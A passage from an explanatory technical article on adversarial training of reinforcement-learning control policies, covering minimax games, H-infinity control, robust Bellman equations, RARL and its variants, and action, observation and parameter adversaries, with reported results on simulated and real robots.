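# Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning policies and the problem of specifying the adversary's reward

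## Why trained policies fail under changed conditions, and the idea of training against an opponent

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, while a learning algorithm scores the results and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting policies often work well in the conditions they trained in and badly elsewhere. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning tries to fix this with a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the policy being trained, the protagonist, so that it encounters hard conditions before deployment. The adversary learns whatever behaviour increases its own reward, and a central difficulty of the method is that this reward may not match what people need the system to do or avoid.

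Friction is a simple example of the problem. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a four-legged robot to follow joystick commands in a simulator where the friction between foot and floor stayed at 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the real robot fell in three of ten trials with this policy. It never fell in ten trials with a second policy, trained on friction values from 0.6 to 1.0. On carpet, the two policies performed about the same. With only ten trials each, all three falls would occur with the first policy about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. The slope test gave stronger evidence. A policy trained only on flat ground, with nothing varied, coped with the flat floor of a lunar-analogue facility but fell in nine of ten trials when crossing the side of an incline.

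*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) reports the same failure in simulated walking and hopping robots, whose scores dropped markedly when the test friction differed from the training friction.

### The decision problem and the game

The source of the failure shows up once one writes down what training maximises. The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as joint angles, tilt and speed. The action $a$ is what the policy does about it; for the robot above, a target position for each of twelve joints. The environment then moves to a new state with some probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and returns a reward $r(s, a)$, a single number. Naik and colleagues' reward rises when the robot keeps to the commanded velocity and falls with slips, falls and heavy motor torque. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting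 for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a rule for where runs start. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A trained policy can fail when $P$ changes, because standard training looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the simulator's $P$ alone. This $P$ depends on friction, mass and motor strength, so changing the friction puts the policy in a different decision process from the one it was trained on.

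A two-player Markov game adds a second set of actions. At each step, the protagonist and the adversary both observe the state and act, and their actions together determine the next state and the protagonist's reward $r$. The game is zero-sum when the adversary's reward is $-r$.

An invented example shows what changes when an opponent picks the conditions. A robot has two gaits, and the floor is either carpet or wet vinyl. The entries are the robot's returns.

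| | Carpet | Wet vinyl |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 2 |
| Shuffling gait | 4 | 5 |

If both floors are equally likely, the fast gait is the best policy on average, earning 6 to the shuffle's 4.5. But if an opponent chooses the floor, the fast gait earns only 2, while the shuffle earns at least 4. The robot can do better still by choosing its gait at random. Using the fast gait one time in nine gives an expected return of about 4.67 on either floor, the most any mixture can guarantee. This mixture is the minimax policy, the policy with the best result against its worst permitted adversary. Its average return is 1.33 lower than the fast gait's, and its worst-case return is 2.67 higher.

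The opponent has a matching strategy: carpet a third of the time, vinyl the rest. Both gaits then earn the robot 4.67, so it gains nothing by switching, and the opponent gains nothing by switching either. A pair of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. Randomising also settles a question about who moves first. If each side had to commit openly to one fixed choice, the robot would get 4 when it committed first and 5 when the opponent did. With mixtures allowed, both orders give 4.67. Pinto and colleagues rely on the same equality for Markov games, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the policies of protagonist and adversary and $R$ is the protagonist's expected return:

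$$\max_\mu \min_\nu R(\mu, \nu) = \min_\nu \max_\mu R(\mu, \nu)$$

### A modelling error as an opponent's move

The reason for treating wet vinyl as an opponent comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory concerned with controllers that keep working when the engineer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Morimoto and Doya, treats a model's error as an outside push on the system. Suppose the model predicts one angle for a pendulum, but the real pendulum is heavier and ends up at another. The same difference would appear if the model were right and something had pushed the pendulum. So the designer can keep the model and add a push, $w$, to represent the error. Random noise describes $w$ poorly because the push depends on what the machine is doing. A pendulum that is heavier than the model assumes errs in the same direction each time it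 swings through the same point. H-infinity control therefore designs the controller to handle the worst push.

The guarantee comes from the small gain theorem, which treats the controlled machine and the modelling error as a feedback loop. Disturbances cause deviations in the machine's behaviour, and the modelling error turns those deviations into new disturbances. Let $g$ be the largest factor, or gain, by which the controlled machine can amplify a disturbance into a deviation. If the modelling error has a gain below $1/g$, the deviation shrinks on each pass around the loop and the system stays stable. A controller that holds $g$ to 2 therefore keeps the system stable under every stable modelling error with a gain below 0.5, and the designer doesn't have to specify which parameter is wrong.

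Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game. The controller picks its inputs $u$ to make the following quantity small, and the disturber picks $w$ to make it large:

$$\int_0^\infty \left( \lVert z \rVert^2 - g^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 \right) dt$$

The first term is the size of the error $z$. The second penalizes the disturber for the force it uses. If the system starts from rest and the controller can keep the total at or below zero against every disturbance, its gain is at most $g$.

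This protection reduces performance under normal conditions. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that controllers tuned for expected cost can break under small changes in the dynamics, while H-infinity controllers are provably robust but tend to be too cautious. For linear systems facing a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, they bounded the extra cost that a robust controller incurs when no adversary is present. Their upper and lower bounds both scale as $1/g^4$.

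Operations researchers reached the same game from statistics. Someone who estimates transition probabilities from data knows them only to within some error, and the best policy for the estimate can be a bad one for the truth. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaced each single estimate with a set of probability distributions $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$, large enough to contain the truth at a chosen level of confidence. The value of a policy is then its lowest expected return over everything the sets allow. Iyengar describes this as a contest in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the probabilities. The best achievable value satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for solving decision processes:

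$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_p\left[ r + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

The recursion needs an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action must not restrict its choices for any other. This can give the adversary more freedom than the real environment has. A real floor might have one unknown friction value throughout, for example, but a rectangular adversary may make it low-friction under one posture of the robot and high-friction under the next. Iyengar acknowledged that the assumption does not always suit the problem. He also proved that one part of it, letting the adversary choose new probabilities at every visit to a state, does no more damage than making it fix them once, as long as the policy never changes over time.

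Iyengar (2005) is the journal version of this work. In the same year, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also showed that the order of play makes no difference in this game, and that for well-chosen sets the robust recursion takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one. In a path-planning example, their robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. The algorithm in their shorter conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, updates a value for every state and every action in turn, which limits the approach because a walking robot has a continuum of both.

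Morimoto and Doya had already tried learning the opponent instead, in a 2000 conference paper and a 2005 journal article. Their actor-disturber-critic has three learned parts. The critic predicts future reward, the actor chooses the control input and the disturber chooses the disturbance $w$. Each step's reward is the task reward plus $g^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$, a bonus for withstanding the disturbance. The actor and disturber both add small random variations to their outputs. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the variation it has just tried and the disturber shifts away from its own. The method has no solution if $g$ is too small, because the disturber is then penalized too little for using force.

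They tested this on a pendulum. In a linear version of the task, the learned controller and disturber came close to the exact solution given by theory. In the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from below, they trained with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested at 3 kg and 0.3. Only the robust controller still got the pendulum upright, although the standard one needed fewer swings under the training conditions. This demonstrates the idea, but only on one toy task with one changed set of conditions, so it doesn't show how well the method generalizes. Pinto and colleagues later used the same game with deep neural networks and simulated legged robots.

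### Domain randomisation, the main alternative

Most engineers who want a robust policy use a simpler method, domain randomisation, which trains the policy in environments whose physical parameters are drawn at random, with no adversary. Naik and colleagues' second walking policy was trained this way. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the range of parameters, whereas minimax training maximises the lowest return.

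*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method...* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) compares randomisation with a method that trains the policy alongside a running estimate of the worst parameter values. On one version of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, randomisation averaged 6,320 points across the parameter range but only 1,640 at the worst setting. The max-min method averaged 5,440 and scored 4,130 at its worst setting. As in the payoff table, the average falls and the worst case improves, but here the worst case improves by much more for each point lost on average.

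On six of their nineteen tasks, however, randomisation had a better worst-case score than the max-min method, though in some of them only narrowly. They suggest that optimising a worst case may be less stable than optimising an average. In *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, randomisation has a higher worst-case score than Pinto and colleagues' learned adversary on all but three tasks. The added complexity of training an adversary is therefore justified only if it improves on randomisation, which is simpler and already performs well.

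Randomisation clearly struggles at the limits of what its designers chose to randomise. *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026) describes a robot that learned to push objects of varying weight and slipperiness. The robot fails to move 0.5% of objects that resist with less than 90 newtons of friction, and 64 to 88% of those above 120. The failure rate rises sharply near 94 newtons, the largest force in training.

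Leaving a parameter out of the randomisation altogether can be worse. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid trained with randomisation walked at 0.42 metres per second in a second simulator when commanded to walk at 0.8. When the test added stiffness to the joints, the policies from two of three training runs collapsed completely and the third did not move forward. Policies trained with joint-torque perturbations still walked at 0.36 metres per second, although they had not encountered joint stiffness in training either. This fits the control theorists' claim that a general-purpose disturbance can stand in for errors nobody listed.

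### What any adversarial method has to decide

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write adversarial training in a form general enough to cover most of these methods. The protagonist maximises its return in an environment disturbed by $\xi^*$, and $\xi^*$ is whichever permitted adversary does best by the adversary's own objective:

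$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi \in \mathcal{B}} \Delta(\xi)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}$ is the disturbance budget, which limits what the adversary may change and by how much. Morimoto and Doya's disturber pushes a pendulum, and Iyengar's adversary changes transition probabilities.

The method for finding the minimum is a separate choice. Nilim and El Ghaoui compute it to a chosen accuracy at every state. Pinto and colleagues train a second neural network to search for it, alternating between training this network and the first.

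The remaining term, $\Delta$, determines what the adversary is rewarded for. Schott and colleagues set it equal to the protagonist's return, which is the usual choice, but note that their approach would work with others. Morimoto and Doya's disturber is also penalized for the force it uses. A designer could instead reward the adversary for causing collisions, or for making the system violate a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Changing $\Delta$ makes the adversary search for different failures, even if the budget and training procedure stay the same.

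## How the protagonist and adversary are trained in turn

Pinto and colleagues named their algorithm RARL, after the title of their paper. It trains two neural networks to play the zero-sum Markov game described earlier. In each state $s_t$, the protagonist $\mu$ picks an action $a_t$, such as a motor force, and the adversary $\nu$ picks a disturbance $b_t$, such as a push on the robot's foot. Over a run of $T$ steps, the protagonist's objective is

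$$R(\mu, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, b_t) \right]$$

and the adversary's objective is $-R(\mu, \nu)$. This is the negated reward, and it saves the designer from writing a second reward function.

Solving this game exactly at every training step would be far too slow, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL instead holds one player still while it improves the other:

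```
start with a random protagonist μ and a random adversary ν
repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_μ times:                  (ν stays frozen)
        play a batch of runs with μ and ν
        score every step with r
        update μ to raise its total score
    repeat N_ν times:                  (μ stays frozen)
        play a new batch of runs with μ and ν
        score every step with −r
        update ν to raise its total score
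```

Freezing the adversary makes it part of the environment. Its pushes follow fixed probabilities in each state, so the protagonist faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard learning algorithm can train it. The same is true when the protagonist is frozen and the adversary trains. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy. After training, the engineer keeps the protagonist's policy $\mu$ and discards the adversary's policy $\nu$. The alternating updates are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium and can become unstable.

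Some versions train both players at once instead of freezing one while the other learns. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) updated both players from the same batch of runs, which halves the number of runs needed. They also built a real pendulum with two motors on one axle, one for each player. They trained in simulation and then for about 300 episodes on the machine, and afterward clipped weights of up to 80 grams to the 271-gram rod. As the weight increased, the standard policy soon stopped working, while the adversarially trained one kept a much higher average reward.

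### One round on the inverted pendulum

In the simplest of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, a pole stands on a cart that slides along a track. The protagonist pushes the cart left or right, and the adversary pushes on the middle of the pole. Both observe the position and velocity of the cart and the pole. The reward is 1 for each step the pole stays up, up to 1,000.

Suppose training has just begun and the adversary's pushes are close to random. The pole leans slightly right, the protagonist drives the cart right to get back underneath it, and the adversary happens to push the pole left, which helps. Both players choose their actions partly at random, so the runs vary, but the pole stays up for 300 steps on average (the numbers here are invented). The protagonist's updates make the actions from the longer runs more likely, and after a few batches the average reaches 600.

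The protagonist's policy then stays fixed while the adversary trains. The adversary receives a reward of −1 for every step the pole stays up, so a run of 600 steps gives it −600 and a run of 200 steps gives it −200. Its updates therefore favour pushes that end runs early, such as pushing right when the pole already leans right. The average run drops to 250 steps. In the next round, the protagonist trains against these more effective pushes.

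Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed a leaning pole further over when the cart was standing still. But when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction the cart was already going. The cart then has to speed up to stay underneath, and it may run out of track. A push the other way would do less damage, since the cart could recover by slowing down. Gu and colleagues saw something similar with a pendulum. Their adversary sometimes pushed in the same direction as the protagonist, so that the rod swung past the top and fell down the other side.

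### Why the adversary learns

A learned adversary concentrates on the disturbances that make the current protagonist fail. Pinto and colleagues compared this to hard-example mining, where a classifier trains mostly on the examples it gets wrong. Random pushes or a fixed rule for pushing would take less computation. They rejected the fixed rule because the protagonist could learn to counter that one pattern and nothing else, and random pushes because there are too many possible disturbances to sample, perhaps more than there are actions.

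This is a reasonable argument, but their experiments didn't test it, because the baseline policy trained with no disturbance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, compared RARL with both random forces and no disturbance on two pendulum tasks, using 20 random seeds per method. On the single pendulum, they measured the cost of holding the pole up against a constant sideways force of 6. The cost was 28.5 after training with RARL and 28.8 after training with no disturbance, so the learned adversary made almost no difference. Training with random forces made the policy worse, with a cost of 41.0.

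On a double pendulum, by contrast, training with random forces produced lower costs than RARL for test forces up to 2 and in most tests with changed masses, while RARL did better at forces of 4 and 6. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because the random forces came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, while the adversary's were capped at 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double. Lee and Lee also trained an adversary to maximise the task cost relative to the square of the force it used. On the double pendulum, training against this adversary beat training with random forces at every force level, with a cost of 0.62 compared with 2.54 at a force of 2. So training against a learned adversary can work better than training with random forces, but RARL doesn't reliably do so.

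### The worst-percentile argument

Pinto and colleagues also gave a statistical reason for their method. They wanted to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, such as the worst tenth when $\alpha = 0.1$. They argued that an adversary that minimises the protagonist's reward samples from these worst cases, and that the force available to it takes the place of $\alpha$, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller $\alpha$.

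*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) computes the percentile directly. It draws simulators with different masses, friction and joint properties, runs the policy once in each, ranks the returns and updates the policy only on the worst runs, typically the bottom 10%. This requires a list of parameters to vary and a probability distribution over them. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list everything that might differ, so they had the adversary apply forces instead.

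There is also an exact link between CVaR and an adversary, but the adversary is of another kind. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, considered one that multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor $\delta_t$. The factors must leave valid probabilities, and their product along any run may not exceed a budget $\eta$:

$$\delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \eta$$

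They proved that the expected result under the worst such adversary equals the CVaR at $\alpha = 1/\eta$.

Suppose a robot falls in 10% of runs, earning a return of 0, and earns 100 in the rest. The worst 20% of runs are half falls and half successes, so the CVaR at 0.2 is 50. An adversary with a budget of 5 can raise the probability of a fall from 10% to 50%, which also makes the expected return 50.

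The budget $\eta$ covers the whole run, so an adversary that uses it up early has none left for later. RARL instead limits the force at each step, so its adversary can push up to the limit every time. Multiplying probabilities also affects only events that could already happen, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. If the simulator contains no gusts of wind, their probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied, but RARL's adversary can add a gust by applying a force.

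An adversary with no force and a CVaR with $\alpha = 1$ both give ordinary training. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, however, CVaR approaches the worst return that can occur in the original environment, whereas raising the force limit can keep lowering the return until no policy can do the task, a problem that Pinto and colleagues acknowledged. The percentile argument is best read as a heuristic that stronger adversaries produce worse runs, because no formula converts a force limit in newtons into a percentile such as the worst 10%.

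Even with the exact adversary, finding the best policy against it would be hard. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that an algorithm Chow and colleagues proposed for this can return the wrong policy, however fine its discretization. The algorithm swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum where the swap isn't valid. The equality between CVaR and the worst-case adversary still holds for any fixed policy.

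### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the inverted pendulum, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, a three-link Swimmer, a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Walker2d. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random seeds and compared them with TRPO alone. When run without any disturbance, the best policy from each method scored as follows, with standard deviations.

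| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Without an adversary at test time, the best RARL policies beat the best policies from the TRPO baseline by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, but scored about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The abstract's claim that RARL beats the baseline "even in the absence of the adversary" fits the averages over all 50 seeds better, since RARL scored higher on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solve. On Swimmer and Hopper, the adversary seems to have made good policies more common without improving the best ones, which is still useful because TRPO often failed to learn a stable gait.

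For a harder test, "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) froze each finished protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies did better than the baseline's, but they had an advantage because only they had trained against adversaries of this type.

The tests with changed physics are more informative, since neither method had trained on them. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and of the other robots' torsos, and varied friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They left out Swimmer because mass and friction hardly affect it. As the values moved away from those used in training, RARL's policies kept more of their score than the baseline policies did. RARL's policies also scored higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah for most combinations of mass and friction. This supports the idea that practice against forces can prepare a policy for other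 kinds of change better than training without such practice.

### Delaying the adversary and adding risk

An adversary that starts too early can prevent the protagonist from learning anything. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car on a racetrack, and it never earned any reward when the adversary was present from the start. They therefore let the protagonist drive alone for 550,000 steps, by which time it could drive normally, before adding the adversary. Rajeswaran and colleagues, who used no adversary network, similarly found that training on only the worst runs from the outset was unstable, so they began by training on all runs.

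Pan and colleagues also changed how the players act. In RARL both act at every step. Here they take turns at the wheel, with the protagonist driving for ten steps and the adversary for one. The larger change is an estimate of risk. Each player has a network with ten outputs, and each output gives its own estimate $Q^k(s, a)$ of the future return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ten learn from different random samples of the data, so they tend to disagree about situations the car has rarely met. The variance of the ten estimates serves as the measure of risk. During training, the protagonist and adversary choose actions by

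$$\hat{Q}_P = Q_P - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k], \qquad \hat{Q}_A = Q_A + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k]$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The protagonist avoids actions whose value is uncertain, and the adversary seeks them out. The task reward adds a penalty of 2.5 whenever the car is damaged or stuck, much larger than the reward for a step of good driving.

The experiments compare random disturbances with learned ones, which Pinto and colleagues did not do. The numbers are the average penalty per episode, so values closer to zero are better.

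| Disturbance in training | Tested with none | Tested with random actions | Tested with a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no risk term | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Learned, no risk term | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Learned, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without the risk term, the learned adversary halved the penalty in both disturbed tests but tripled it on a clear track. With the risk term, it did best in every column. The scores are the best each method reached and have no error bars, so the small differences in the first column mean little. The change from −2.0 to −0.1 in the last column is much harder to attribute to chance.

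However, the variance is an imperfect measure of danger because it shows how much the ten estimates differ, and they can be similar for a well-known hazard. If a bend causes a crash one time in a hundred and the car has taken it thousands of times, the variance there may be low.

### RACER, a 2026 revision of the loop

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, take nearly the opposite approach to risk. Pan and colleagues' adversary gets a bonus for risky situations, while the adversary in their method, RACER, gets a penalty for them. The reasoning is that a robot already on its way to the floor learns little from another push. The adversary's reward becomes

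$$r_a = -(r_p + R(s))$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to failure. For a walking robot, $R(s)$ grows as the torso drops below a height of 1.2, as it tilts, and as its speed rises above 2. The designers set these thresholds by hand. The speed term is a strange choice for a task called Walker-Run, because a fast robot may just be running well, and the penalty then gives the adversary an extra reason to slow it down.

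RACER also changes how the players estimate value. Its underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating value. Wu and colleagues found that an adversary's disturbances make the critics' estimates diverge, which makes the lower one too pessimistic, so they added a small penalty on the difference. RACER still trains the players in turn, for 200 rounds with five episodes per player in each.

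To test the finished policies, Wu and colleagues froze them and trained new adversaries against them. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks. On Walker-Run it scored 300 ± 47 to RARL's 258 ± 50, and on Cheetah-Run 310 ± 27 to RARL's 268 ± 52. On Cartpole-Balance the two scored almost the same, 498.5 and 497.8. On Hopper-Stand RACER led by 190 to 153, but its standard deviation was 191, as large as its score. With five seeds per method, the Walker-Run lead is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

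The results for the critic penalty also look noisy. A coefficient of 0.0001 beat no penalty on all four tasks, 0.001 did worse than no penalty on all four, and 0.01 did better again. A real effect would probably change more smoothly with the coefficient. The results also don't show how much the adversary contributed, because the policy trained without one was also tested without one. That policy scored 261 on Walker-Run and 275 on Cheetah-Run, slightly above RARL.

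## What the adversary may change, and how strongly

Most of the adversaries described so far push on the robot's body. An adversary can also alter the commands that reach the motors, the sensor readings that reach the policy, or physical properties such as mass and friction. Each of these changes a different part of the protagonist's decision problem, so a policy may learn to cope with one and still fail under another. The designer must also set the disturbance budget, because a disturbance that is harmless at one strength can be impossible to withstand at another.

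### Forces on the body

A force adds a second input to the physics. The next state follows $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, where $b$ is the adversary's push, and the budget caps its size: $\lVert b \rVert \le b_{\max}$. The protagonist still observes the true state, and its own commands still reach the motors. If the adversary's policy $\nu$ stays fixed, as it does while RARL trains the protagonist, the pushes become part of the physics:

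$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

That simplification fails when the adversary falsifies sensor readings.

### Actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways for an adversary to interfere with commands. Let $a$ be the protagonist's action, $\bar{a}$ the adversary's and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's share. In the replacement version, the machine carries out $a$ with probability $1 - \rho$ and $\bar{a}$ with probability $\rho$. In the blended version, it always carries out a mixture:

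$$(1 - \rho)\, a + \rho\, \bar{a}$$

Replacing the agent's action with the adversary's has been compared to a sudden push, and blending the two actions to a steady force, such as the resistance a robot meets when it is heavier than expected.

The two versions can require different policies. Suppose a car is heading for a tree and can steer anywhere from full left (−1) to full right (1). Its reward is the square of the final steering value, so driving straight earns 0 and a full turn either way earns 1. The adversary has a share of 0.5 and knows the car's policy, but can't see the outcome of any random choice. Under blending, if the car always steers full left, the adversary steers full right and the car earns 0. If the car tosses a coin between full left and full right, no single response cancels both, and the car earns at least 0.25 on average. Under replacement, the car can steer full left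 every time. Half the time its command is used and earns 1, and the rest of the time the adversary steers straight and the car earns 0. The average is 0.5, which a coin toss would not improve.

Tessler and colleagues proved that replacement always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while blending sometimes requires randomness. They also showed that replacement is a special case of the robust decision process that Iyengar studied, in which $\rho$ determines the set of transition probabilities, so the designer chooses one number instead of a set of distributions. For problems small enough to solve with a table of values, their alternating updates for replacement converge to a Nash equilibrium, a guarantee that RARL lacks.

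An action adversary can compute its disturbances from the protagonist's own network instead of using a trained policy. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) did this by moving each command towards actions that the network considered unlikely. On a simulated lunar lander, such attacks cut the ordinary policy's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74, which is in the range where the craft crashes or flies off the screen. A policy trained under the attacks averaged 2.39 when attacked and 2.21 without attacks.

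Those figures are for a budget of 1 on the sum of the sizes of the changes to the two engine commands. When Tan and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 1, training took about twice as long to settle and the robust policy's undisturbed score fell to 1.74. The Euclidean limit is looser because it lets the adversary change both commands by 0.71 at once, whereas the sum limit allows only 0.5 each.

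### Observations

An adversary can falsify the protagonist's observations without altering the physics or the motors. In state $s$, it reports another state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(s)$, usually a small region around $s$. The protagonist picks its action from $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$, but the environment responds to that action from the true state $s$. For example, a wrong GPS reading can make a car turn in the wrong place. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020) named this the state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

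Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false report, and its reward is the negated reward. With the policy fixed, each report leads to the next state with a definite probability:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

These define an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the strongest possible attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this result in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) to train attackers with standard algorithms. The attacker has to be able to run the victim's policy but doesn't need access to the inside of its network. In tests on simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, the strongest earlier attack made the robot stop, which cut its reward to less than a tenth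 of the usual level. The learned attack made the robot run backwards and receive a large negative reward.

Such failures can occur even without a neural network that small input changes can fool, as they can fool an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world, where they computed the optimal policy exactly and stored it in a table. The adversary could shift the reported position by one square, which was enough to lead the agent into the same trap repeatedly. The policy was optimal for an agent that observes its true position, and such an agent gains nothing by keeping its distance from traps.

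An adversary that changes observations makes the protagonist's problem harder than one that applies forces, even when the adversary stays fixed. Suppose the adversary reports square 5 both when the agent is in square 4 and when it is in square 6. A policy that uses only the latest report must act the same way in both squares, but one that remembers its recent moves can often tell them apart. The task is therefore a partially observable decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on history. Zhang and colleagues alternated training between protagonist and adversary, much as in RARL, and found that a network with memory could be more robust than one without.

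Their 2020 paper took another approach, because it found that adversarial training of the kind used for image classifiers was ineffective on many reinforcement-learning tasks. It added a penalty for any policy whose choice of actions changes a lot when the observation changes a little:

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions over actions. The penalty makes the policy smoother, but it treats a harmless change of action the same as a disastrous one.

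### Physical parameters

The adversary can also choose physical constants such as mass and friction. If $\omega$ lists these constants, the protagonist faces transition probabilities $P_\omega(s' \mid s, a)$ for some $\omega$ in a permitted range. Schott and colleagues write a simple version as $\omega = \omega_0 + \eta A$, where $\omega_0$ holds the normal values, $\eta$ is the size of the change, and each entry of $A$ is +1 or −1, so every constant moves up or down.

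A robot's mass doesn't usually change mid-stride, so these adversaries often pick $\omega$ once per run. This makes the disturbances more plausible and the task more likely to stay solvable. But it also hides weaknesses that appear only when a disturbance comes at the worst moment, as Schott and colleagues point out. Some methods compromise by letting parameters change during a run at a limited rate. The policy usually can't observe $\omega$ directly, so memory can help here too. For example, a robot that has just slipped twice has some evidence that the floor is slippery.

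### Training on one disturbance and testing on another

Engineers often train with one kind of disturbance in the hope of protecting against others. Pinto and colleagues, for example, trained with forces and tested with changed masses. Whether this works depends on the disturbance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), Zhai, Luo and colleagues trained policies at normal mass, then tested them on 100 combinations in which the masses of two body parts were scaled by factors from 0.1 to 1.9. The table shows how many combinations each policy handled with a failure rate below 2%.

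| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Forces on the body (RARL) | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Blended actions (Tessler and colleagues) | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Randomised masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |

Training against forces helped on all four tasks. Training against blended actions helped only on the single pendulum. On the other three tasks it produced a worse policy than training with no adversary, though the loss on Hopper was small. Zhai and colleagues suggest that interference at the motors of a robot with several joints may not correspond to any change in its mass. That would fit the single-pendulum result, since a pendulum on a cart is simple enough for a sideways command to have much the same effect as a heavier pole. They also suggest that the action adversary may have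 been too strong, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Replacing the trained adversary with a calculation

Training an adversary requires extra simulation, and a protagonist trained only on disturbed runs may no longer perform well on undisturbed ones. Several recent methods estimate the effect of the worst disturbance without training a second policy to produce it.

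Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do this for actions. Their adversary adds $\delta$ to the command, with each component limited to $\epsilon$. Instead of training a policy to choose $\delta$, they train a second critic that assumes the worst $\delta$ at every future step:

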